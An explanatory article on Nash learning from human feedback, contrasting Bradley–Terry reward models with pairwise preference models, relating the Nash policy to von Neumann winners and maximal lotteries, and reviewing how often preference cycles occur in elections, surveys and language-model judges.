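# Nash learning from human feedback, von Neumann winners and maximal lotteries

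## Pairwise preferences, reward models and zero-sum games

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for training large language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. The older and more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses those choices to give each response a score, then trains the model to produce responses with high scores. NLHF instead uses the choices directly as the payoff of a two-player game and trains the model towards a way of responding that no other way of responding beats on average. Researchers in other fields found this solution much earlier. Social choice theorists, who study how groups should decide, call it a maximal lottery, and researchers on bandit problems, in which a learner finds good actions by trying them, call it the von Neumann winner. The argument for it starts from the fact that majority preferences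 can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can represent.

### From comparisons to rewards

A language model generates a response one token (a small piece of text) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a policy π(y | x), a probability distribution over responses y for each prompt x. Pre-training on large amounts of text produces a first policy, which developers then usually fine-tune on expert answers.

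A labeler is a person, or a model standing in for one, who reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The labeler picks the apology, and the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the winner and the loser. The labeler doesn't have to decide whether the apology deserves a 7 or an 8 out of 10. Comparing responses is easier than scoring them, and Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit this for the success of RLHF in fields from robotics to recommendation.

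Labelers disagree with one another, so the quantity of interest is a probability. Write P(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers y to y′ as a response to x. RLHF usually assumes that all these probabilities come from a hidden reward r(x, y), one number per response, through the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

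The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, and a gap of log 9 (about 2.2) gives 9/10. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since each player has one number and the gap between two players' numbers predicts the result. In a psychological interpretation of the formula, a labeler perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

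Developers fit the reward model by choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most likely. This is the r that minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where w is the winner and l the loser in each record. The loss is close to zero for a record whose winner already has a much higher reward, and it grows as the loser's reward rises above the winner's.

The second step of RLHF trains the policy to maximize

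E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ μ).

Here μ is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that μ would rarely produce. The parameter τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for including the same penalty in its game: a model of human preferences tends to be most accurate on responses like those of the reference policy, and developers may already know that the reference policy is safe.

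This objective has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Developers approximate it by reinforcement learning, because nobody can sum over all possible responses. If two responses are equally likely under μ and their rewards differ by log 9, the better one gets 90% of the probability at τ = 1, 75% at τ = 2, and nearly 99% at τ = 1/2. As τ falls towards zero, the probability of the highest-reward response approaches 1, however small its lead. Swamy and colleagues point out that if half the labelers prefer one response and half prefer another, noise in the data will give one of them a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximizes reward will then produce that one almost every time.

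### Three consistent groups, one inconsistent majority

Rewards are numbers, and numbers come in an order. If r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C), so a reward model can never represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It is tempting to reply that only a confused person would have such preferences. But a population can have them without containing a single confused person. This is the Condorcet paradox, and three groups of equal size are enough to produce it:

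| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, each by a majority of 2/3. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle even though every labeler has a consistent ranking. Munos and colleagues obtain the same three majorities from three people who each privately score the responses and always prefer the higher score.

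Suppose someone fits a Bradley–Terry reward to this population, with every pair compared equally often. The three responses are in symmetrical positions, so the best fit gives them all the same reward. The fitted model then predicts that each response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, when in fact one of them is preferred two-thirds of the time. More data does not help, because the error comes from the form of the model.

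Three equal groups need not produce a cycle. In an example from *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021), 900 voters split evenly between the rankings A-B-C, A-C-B and B-C-A. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. A is therefore a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option. A reward model would correctly put A on top, but it would still get the probabilities wrong. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so odds of two to one for A over B and for B over C imply odds of four to one for A over C, a probability of 4/5 rather than the actual 2/3. The Bradley–Terry assumption can thus fail even without a cycle, but when there is a cycle, there is no defensible "best" response for a reward to pick out.

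### Rock, paper, scissors

The options in rock, paper, scissors form a cycle, so none of them is best. Suppose the loser pays the winner 1, and neither player pays on a tie. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A player who always picks rock will lose to anyone who notices, so sensible players randomize. Game theorists call a probability distribution over actions a mixed strategy.

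A best response is a strategy that does best against a given opponent. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every time. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so it gains 1/4 per round on average. If the opponent plays each action a third of the time, every strategy gains zero on average. When both players use this uniform mixture, neither can gain by switching. A pair of strategies that are best responses to each other is called a Nash equilibrium.

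John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has such a solution. Let M be the table of payoffs to the first player, p the first player's mixed strategy and q the second player's. His minimax theorem states that

max over p of min over q of pᵀMq = min over q of max over p of pᵀMq.

On the left, the first player commits to a mixed strategy, and the second replies knowing what it is. On the right, the order is reversed. The order matters if the players can't randomize. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, the player who has to announce an action first loses 1 and the other wins 1. With mixed strategies, the two sides are equal, so committing first is no disadvantage. Their common value is called the value of the game. If the game is symmetric, so that the players can swap seats without changing anything, this value must be zero, because any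 advantage one player could guarantee would also be available to the other.

The preferences of the three groups of labelers form a game of rock, paper, scissors with smaller payoffs. The margin of one response over another is P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2. In the cycle, A has a margin of 1/6 over B, B over C, and C over A. Replacing 1 with 1/6 in the payoff table doesn't change the equilibrium, which still gives each response a probability of 1/3. Some papers use payoffs from −1 to 1, which doubles every margin and also leaves the equilibrium unchanged. When the three margins differ, the equilibrium probabilities are no longer equal and can be computed by linear programming.

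The preference game extends this to whole policies. Two players each choose a policy, a prompt x comes from some distribution ρ, each policy produces a response, and the payoff is the margin between the two. The first player solves

max over π of min over π′ of E[P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2], with x ~ ρ, y ~ π(· | x), y′ ~ π′(· | x).

The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, and a policy π that solves it, called the Nash policy, wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. If a prompt has a Condorcet winner among its responses, the Nash policy produces that response with certainty. If a Bradley–Terry reward describes the labelers' preferences exactly, the response with the highest reward is a Condorcet winner, so solving the game and maximizing the reward select the same response when neither includes a KL penalty. The two methods give different results when majority preferences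 cycle.

A language model's developers are in the position of the player who commits first, because they settle on a policy and a competitor can then look for the policy that does best against it. The guarantee covers the policy's average over its own random draws, not any single response. In the three-group example, the Nash policy produces A, B or C with equal probability, and whichever one it produces, two thirds of the labelers would have preferred a particular alternative. No policy can prevent this in a cycle, but randomizing prevents any rival from beating the policy consistently.

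### From Condorcet to language models

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued for choosing the option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, while his contemporary Borda favoured giving every option a score. Condorcet recognised that such an option may not exist and, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), regarded those cases as ties. In 1965 the mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed breaking the ties by picking an option at random, using a lottery (a set of probabilities over the options) that no other lottery beats. His method used only which option won each pair and ignored the size of the majority. Fishburn (1984) arrived at the idea independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, allowed the size of the majorities to count, and used axioms to justify a lottery that is "socially as preferred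 as every other lottery". Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have all rediscovered the idea since, according to Brandl and colleagues.

The von Neumann winner entered machine learning through research on search engines. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two actions, for instance two rankings of the same web pages, and sees only which one the user prefers. Most earlier work had assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption, named the von Neumann winner, and extended it from single actions to policies that take the user and the query into account. They also found algorithms whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, provided that an ordinary classification method can search the policies.

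Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, made the von Neumann winner the goal of RLHF for preferences that no reward explains, and reduced finding it to known problems in multi-agent reinforcement learning. They credit Chen and others with pursuing the same goal in 2022, using an algorithm that needs little data but generally too much computation. In December 2023 Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to fine-tuning language models and called the method NLHF. They used a learned preference model as the payoff, added the KL penalty and tested the method on text summarization. A month later Swamy and colleagues proved that, because the game is symmetric, one policy can train against itself without a second player, and the average of its successive versions approaches the equilibrium. They tested this on simulated control tasks,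 not on language models.

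## How a preference model scores two responses without a reward

The preference game needs a payoff for every pair of responses, but nobody can collect votes on every pair. NLHF gets the missing payoffs from a preference model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and two responses y and y′ and estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x). Unlike a reward model, it doesn't have to give each response its own score.

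### From labelers' choices to a probability

A preference model is usually a language model with an altered output. In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues put the original text and two summaries into one input, with an instruction to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. The model computes a raw score for every possible next token, and they treat the score of one chosen token as the log-odds that the first summary wins, which is log(P/(1 − P)) for a probability P. The logistic function σ converts the log-odds to a probability. A model that already follows instructions can make rough comparisons before it is trained on human choices, and that training then refines it.

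The training loss is cross-entropy, which for a record with winner w and loser l equals −log P(w ≻ l | x). A reward model uses the same loss, but here P doesn't have to come from a difference between two rewards. Suppose 70 of 100 labelers prefer y to y′. Predicting 0.5 for P(y ≻ y′ | x) gives an average loss of 0.69 per label, predicting 0.9 gives 0.76, and predicting 0.7 gives the minimum, 0.61. The loss is always lowest at the true share, so a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would learn exactly what fraction of labelers prefers y.

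### Swapping the two responses

If y wins 70% of its comparisons with y′, then y′ must win the other 30%. In general,

P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1.

Munos and colleagues assume from the start that preferences are antisymmetric, meaning that the probability of preferring one response to another and the probability of the reverse sum to 1. A response therefore has a probability of exactly 1/2 of being preferred to itself. Without antisymmetry, the preference game could favor one of the two player positions. Its value might then differ from zero, and a policy could appear to beat an exact copy of itself.

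A network that takes both responses in one input does not automatically satisfy the equation. Most language models process text from left to right, so the second response's tokens can draw on the first response but not the other way round. This can cause position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its position in the input. Developers usually shuffle the order of the responses in the training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that shuffling helps but leaves the outputs highly asymmetric.

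There is a simple repair, which is to run the model in both orders and average. Write Q(y, y′) for the model's probability that the response in first position is better when y comes first. Then set

P(y ≻ y′) = ½ [Q(y, y′) + 1 − Q(y′, y)].

Suppose y wins with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The average is 0.7, and the same calculation for y′ gives 0.3. The two averages always add up to 1, whatever the network outputs, but each comparison requires two calls.

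Averaging over the two orders guarantees antisymmetry but not accuracy. A judge that always picks the first response gets an average of 1/2 for every pair, which is antisymmetric but doesn't show which response is better. A milder bias pulls the average toward 1/2. Suppose the true probability that y is preferred is 0.73 (log-odds of 1), and coming first adds 2 to a response's log-odds. The model then gives y a probability of 0.95 in first position and 0.27 in second, and the average is only 0.61. Averaging the log-odds, which are 3 and −1, recovers the correct value of 1. This works because the bias here is constant, but a real judge's bias may vary from pair to pair.

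### Dependence on the data

Munos and colleagues give another argument for preference models, which is that changing the mix of responses being compared can change a fitted reward, even with infinite data. Like a chess rating, the reward summarizes how a response did against its particular opponents.

In the three-group population from the previous section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Suppose the policy that generates the data produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, and labelers compare pairs of its samples. Then A is compared with B, and B with C, eight times as often each as C is compared with A. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts A's reward about 0.48 above B's, and B's about 0.48 above C's. It therefore predicts that A beats C 72% of the time, although two thirds of the labelers prefer C.

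If the policy had mostly produced C, the fit would have given B the highest reward, and if it had mostly produced A, the highest reward would have gone to C. The highest reward goes to whichever response beats the most common one. A developer who repeatedly trains on this reward, collects new data and fits again can end up moving the policy from A to C to B and back to A.

An ideal preference model doesn't have this problem. It takes both responses as input, and the correct output for A against C is 1/3 no matter how often anyone compares them. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers could keep the same preference model across several rounds of training and add new data to it, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model each round.

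Reward models and preference models differ less in their dependence on the data than it may seem. If a Bradley–Terry reward describes the labelers exactly, unlimited data will recover it (up to an added constant) from any mix of pairs that connects all the responses. With unlimited data and connected pairs, the learned reward therefore depends on the mix only when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Munos and colleagues also concede that a real preference model, with limited data and an imperfect network, depends on which responses the labelers saw, because it will be more accurate where it has more data. Even their result for the ideal case covers only pairs that the data-generating policies could produce. They expect a preference model to be much less sensitive to the data than a reward model, but they have not measured this. The sensitivity matters because training moves the policy towards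 new responses, where it may exploit the preference model's mistakes.

### Two numbers instead of one

A model that processes pairs jointly takes K(K − 1)/2 calls to compare K responses with one another, or twice that if it scores each pair in both orders. For 100 responses this means 4,950 or 9,900 calls, while a reward model needs 100. The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues also needs only 100, and it can still represent cyclic preferences.

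The GPM gives each response an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two of them, so y has the embedding (a, b) and y′ has (a′, b′). The log-odds that y beats y′ are

s(y ≻ y′) = a·b′ − a′·b, and P(y ≻ y′) = σ(s(y ≻ y′)).

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so antisymmetry holds automatically. A product with this property is called skew-symmetric. The network processes each response without the other, so position bias can't arise, but the network also can't compare the responses before embedding them.

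If every response has b = 1, the formula reduces to a − a′, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the reward. All the embeddings then lie on a horizontal line. A cycle becomes possible once they can go around the origin. Place three responses at equal distances on a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The formula gives 1 · √3/2 − (−1/2) · 0 = √3/2, or about 0.87, for A against B, and the same number for B against C and C against A. Each response therefore beats the next with probability σ(0.87), about 0.70. Shrinking the circle's radius to about 0.89 gives the 2/3 of the three-group example. In general, two responses on a circle of radius 1 have log-odds equal to the sine of the angle from the first to the second, so a response is more likely than not to beat any response less than half a turn ahead of it and to lose to any less than half a turn behind.

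Larger versions use several such pairs of numbers and add the products, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs may represent different qualities, such as correctness or style. They prove that 2n numbers per response are enough to reproduce any antisymmetric table of log-odds for n responses. But a language model can produce far too many responses to use 2n numbers for each, and their experiments use between two and eight, which the theorem doesn't guarantee is enough.

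The GPM paper tests the model on cycles using four datasets built from UltraFeedback, a collection of model responses with ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. On held-out comparisons from the same dataset as the training comparisons, the GPM was correct 100% of the time and a Bradley–Terry model between 50% and 63%. The paper likens the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, which is a little unfair. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so 63% is close to the best a reward model could do if all three pairs are equally common. The experiment confirms that the GPM can represent a cycle, but not that it can find cycles in ordinary human preferences.

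On RewardBench, a benchmark where the task is to pick the better of two responses, the GPM beat the Bradley–Terry model by 5.5 to 7.4 percentage points when both started from a 2-billion-parameter language model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the advantage fell to between 0.8 and 1.3 points. A single pair can't form a cycle, so the GPM's ability to represent cycles doesn't directly explain these gains.

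Zhang and colleagues train the policy on the log-odds s instead of the probability P, which can change the game's equilibrium. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6 each. The equilibrium gives C a probability of 0.67 if the payoffs are margins and 0.73 if they are log-odds, because log-odds give more weight to lopsided majorities. A Condorcet winner wins both games, but in a cycle like this one, only margins produce the maximal lottery.

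### Bilinear preferences and the cost of errors

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a close relative of the GPM:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = μ(φ(x, y)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y′)).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d known features of a response, and μ is an increasing function with μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1, such as σ. Θ is an unknown d × d skew-symmetric matrix, meaning Θᵀ = −Θ. This model learns the product from fixed features, whereas the GPM learns the embeddings and uses a fixed product. To keep Θ skew-symmetric during fitting, one can set Θ = (A − Aᵀ)/2 for any d × d matrix A, which is the matrix counterpart of averaging both orders.

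Lee and colleagues' main result bounds how much an opponent can exploit a policy learned from a wrong estimate of Θ. The learner solves the estimated game with a penalty such as KL, and an opponent who knows the true preferences plays a best response to the resulting policy. They prove that the opponent's advantage, in the true game with the same penalty, is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error, so cutting the error to a tenth cuts the bound to a hundredth. Without a penalty, their bound shrinks only in proportion to the error.

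The proof relies on the true matrix and the estimate both being skew-symmetric. Their difference is then skew-symmetric too, so to a first approximation the error cancels when the policy plays against itself. An opponent can exploit the error only by moving away from the policy, and the penalty discourages large moves. The argument works for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as a quadratic, and not just for KL.

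They use this to derive guarantees for a learner that collects comparisons as it goes. The sum of the opponent's advantages over T rounds grows no faster than (log T)² if the features are known, the bilinear formula is exactly right with μ = σ, and the learner has an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction in the feature space. The guarantee weakens as coverage of the least explored direction gets worse, so the bound explicitly includes the dependence on data that Munos and colleagues acknowledge. Lee and colleagues argue that sampling from several models, or at several levels of randomness, provides reasonable coverage in practice. That seems plausible for ordinary responses but less so for the strange ones that a policy may come to produce during training.

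### Ties

Many labelers will be indifferent between the two responses, but antisymmetry requires the two preference probabilities to add up to 1, so indifference can't have its own probability. The standard solution is to count half of the indifferent labelers for each response. If 40% prefer A, 30% prefer B and 30% are indifferent, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45.

Counting each indifferent person as half a vote for each response makes the Nash policy a maximal lottery. Social choice theorists define the maximal lottery by the number of people who prefer A minus the number who prefer B, and indifferent people don't affect this difference. In the example, the difference is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 of the population, twice A's margin of 0.05. The same factor of two applies to every pair, so it doesn't change the equilibrium. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalence for any number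 of responses in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*.

Leaving out the halves can reverse the result. Suppose the payoff counts only strict preferences, so that A scores 0.4 against B, B scores 0.3 against A, and each scores 0 against itself. Always producing A then has a worst case of 0, because the opponent may also produce A. The policy with the best worst case produces A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7, which favours the response that fewer people prefer. With the halves included, the best such policy always produces A.

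Discarding ties is a subtler mistake. If 2% prefer A, 1% prefer B and everyone else is indifferent, A's margin should be 0.005. Without the indifferent labelers, A wins two thirds of the votes and its margin rises to 1/6, as large as any in the three-group cycle. A still beats B, but a trivial difference counts as much as a serious one, which can change the probabilities in a cycle.

Most datasets record only which response a labeler picked. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this is enough if indifferent labelers pick at random, since their choices will then split evenly without any correction. Indifferent labelers may instead pick whichever response comes first, so the order on the screen should be randomized. Random order doesn't help if they follow some other habit, such as picking the longer response, and the habit will then look like a real preference in the data.

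Counting indifference as half a vote for each response also hides how many people are indifferent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equal groups, each of which cares about only one pair of responses and is indifferent about the other two pairs. This produces the same cycle of two-thirds majorities as the Condorcet paradox, so a preference model gives the same probabilities for a population that disagrees about every pair as for one that is mostly indifferent.

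## How often collective preferences form cycles

Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent cycles, but how much this matters depends on how often they occur. One person's choices can form a cycle, and so can the majority preferences of people who are each consistent but disagree with one another, as in the example of the three equal groups.

In 1969, Amos Tversky tested whether individuals make cyclic choices by offering them pairs of gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with slightly worse odds. Some people chose the larger prize when the odds looked similar but the better odds when the gambles were further apart, so their choices formed a cycle. Later re-analyses disputed how many of these cycles were more than random variation in repeated choices. A preference model can't distinguish cyclic preferences from random variation, because P(y ≻ y′ | x) is only the chance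 that a random labeler picks y. Theoretical work on how often cycles occur mostly assumes that every labeler has a consistent ranking.

### When a reward can match the majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) study a weaker condition on rewards than the Bradley–Terry model imposes in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They require only that r(y) > r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′. They prove that if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

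The first section showed that a cycle rules out a reward. Conversely, if there is no cycle, we can construct a reward. We start at any response and keep moving to one that beats the current one. Without cycles, we can never return to an earlier response, so we must reach one that nothing beats. We give that response the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest. To detect cycles, it is enough to check triples. Suppose a longer cycle begins with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, the three form a cycle. If A beats C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of three.

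The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but RLHF may not find it. Liu and colleagues give an example with five labelers. Two rank the responses A-B-C and three rank them C-A-B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. But all five labelers prefer A to B, so A's average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for C, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives A the highest reward. RLHF and Nash learning can therefore disagree even when there is no cycle, so finding that cycles are rare would weaken the case for preference models but not eliminate it.

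Not every cycle changes the Nash policy. If a fourth response beats all three members of a cycle, it is the Condorcet winner and the policy produces it. A cycle and a Condorcet winner can therefore both exist, and Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of each.

### Random rankings

Suppose each of m labelers independently draws a ranking of n responses, with all rankings equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. With at least three labelers and three responses, Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle appears with probability at least

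1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Even with only three labelers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if each labeler ranks the responses independently and uniformly at random. The labelers form a cycle over a given triple only if the second and third labelers' rankings are the two rotations of the first's, such as B-C-A and C-A-B when the first is A-B-C. This has probability 2/36, or 1/18. Separate groups of three responses are independent, so if n responses are split into such groups, the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3), which is about 15% for 99 responses and 0.3% for 300. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower, because this calculation ignores triples that include responses from different groups.

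The result has the same form under the Luce model, which lets some responses be more popular than others. Each response i has a weight λᵢ, and a labeler ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. The result requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive bounds, and its constants depend on those bounds and on m.

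Under either model the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three labelers the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. To see where this comes from, take a response that is k-th on all three lists. Roughly k²/n others rank above it on any two given lists, and a single such response is enough to beat it, so k can't be much larger than √n. The chance of being in the top √n on all three lists is (1/√n)³ = n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, which multiplies this by n and gives n^(−1/2). With five labelers the exponent is −2/3. As m grows through the odd numbers it approaches −1, which is its value for every even m, and a hundred times as many responses then make a winner about a hundred times less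 likely.

The Luce result is a problematic basis for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. In the Luce model, a random labeler prefers y to y′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′), where λ and λ′ are the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ, so in the large population that the model describes, a reward model is exactly right and there are no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from counting the votes of a fixed number of labelers. They are real if those labelers are the only people whose preferences matter, but they are sampling error if the labelers are a sample from a larger public, as is usually the case. Impartial culture has a similar problem, since it makes every pair an exact tie in the population.

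Knowing that a cycle exists somewhere is also not very informative, because a language model can produce an enormous number of responses and the cycle may involve three that no sensible policy would ever give. The share of triples that form cycles is more informative. Liu and colleagues sampled random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% are cyclic. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact figure as 1/16. Under impartial culture with many voters, the share is 8.77%. Both figures assume that people's rankings have no common structure, and they are far too high for real electorates.

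### Elections and surveys

Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, used German surveys from 1977 to 2019 in which people rated politicians from −5 to 5. Song converted the ratings to rankings, checked every triple of politicians in each of 1,022 surveys, and found cycles in 206 of 181,579 triples. That is 0.11%, compared with 6.25% (1/16) for random mixes of rankings. Song also describes an analysis of Netflix film ratings in which around 0.05% of triples formed cycles.

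Cycles also appear to be rare in national elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries. A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru in 2011. They then resampled each survey's respondents 10,000 times to see how easily the result could change. About 74% of the Peruvian resamples had no cycle, and none had one after respondents were weighted to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Four other elections had a Condorcet winner but a cycle among lower-ranked options.

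These voters disagreed a great deal, so disagreement alone doesn't produce cycles. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, describe the preferences of a large population as heterogeneous and "thus, often intransitive", but intransitivity doesn't follow from heterogeneity. If all voters judge parties by their distance on a left–right scale, there will be a Condorcet winner however sharply they disagree. Adding dimensions doesn't necessarily create cycles. Song notes that when voters' ideal positions follow a normal distribution in several dimensions and each voter prefers the nearest candidate, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as the number of voters grows.

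Some collections of rankings lack an unbeaten option more often than others. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers political elections and other rankings, including Formula 1 and Tour de France results. In 86% of its cases, one option beats every other, and in another 8%, some option ties at least one other but loses to none. For rankings of cities, the shares are 37% and 28%, so every option loses to some other in about a third of cases.

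It's unclear whether responses to a prompt are more like parties or cities. A few familiar conflicts organize most voters' opinions about parties. A request for advice or a poem may have nothing comparable, and labelers may weigh accuracy, warmth and length in unrelated ways. But many prompts have some responses that are plainly better than others, and almost everyone will rank those the same way.

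### True cycles and sampling noise

The direct test is to count cycles in people's comparisons of model responses, but with few labelers per pair, a raw count can include many cycles that the population doesn't have. Suppose 60% of a population prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. These majorities don't form a cycle, but if a different labeler judges each pair, the three choices will form one 24% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. Taking the majority of 25 labelers for each pair reduces this to 13%, and taking the majority of 101 reduces it to 2%. False cycles also appear when all voters rank all the options. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes simulations in which small samples of voters produce cycles although the population they come from has none.

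Near-ties can also produce true cycles. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that, under random rankings, cycles become much more likely when all the pairwise contests are close. But these cycles have small margins, so ignoring them does little harm. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with 51% each, a policy that always produces A loses to C by 51 to 49, compared with two to one against its best rival in the three-group example.

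Common preference datasets are poorly suited to measuring how often cycles occur. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines existing sources into 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. One source is Chatbot Arena, where a user sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. A single pair can't form a cycle. Another source takes comments from sites such as Reddit and treats a later comment with a higher score as preferred to an earlier one. Because these preferences come from scores, they can't form a cycle even if the readers' own preferences did. Measuring this properly requires at least three responses to each prompt and, as the 60% example shows, many labelers for each pair.

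### Language models as judges

Language models often stand in for human labelers, and researchers can have them compare every pair repeatedly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used two older OpenAI models to compare three other models' responses to each instruction in a benchmark, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and 8.5% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% throughout, not far from what coin flips would produce.

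Position bias explains much of this cycling. For over 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed at least one of its three preferences when the responses swapped places. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where the order made no difference. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, however, they found no cycles among 20 models. That is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for training, because the policy has to choose a response to each prompt separately.

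Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four other models judge summaries by eight systems. When the criterion was coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. Even a 1% cycle rate, scattered at random, would affect about 43% of documents, because eight summaries make 56 triples. In the worst case, Mistral Small produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples for one document. Coin flips would average 14, and the maximum for eight items is 20.

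Gupta and Kumar call the violations "sparse noise" in one place and "not random noise" in another. They show that cycles cluster in a few documents, typically those whose summaries differ only subtly in quality. Noise would also have the most effect on these documents.

Repeating the comparisons helps to separate true cycles from noise, because a true cycle has to persist across rounds. Consistency within one round doesn't show that a judge has stable preferences. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a judge that invents a new random ranking in every round never produces a cycle within a round.

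Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeated their comparisons many times. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four domains, using four wordings of the question and both orders of the items. The paper rejects the hypothesis that the choices came from one hidden ranking plus independent noise, even within a fixed wording and order. Its test is stricter than a search for cycles. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of the two majorities. If A beats B and B beats C with 70% each, but A beats C with only 60%, the choices fail the test without forming a cycle. The paper describes one cycle, in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old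 woman over the athlete.

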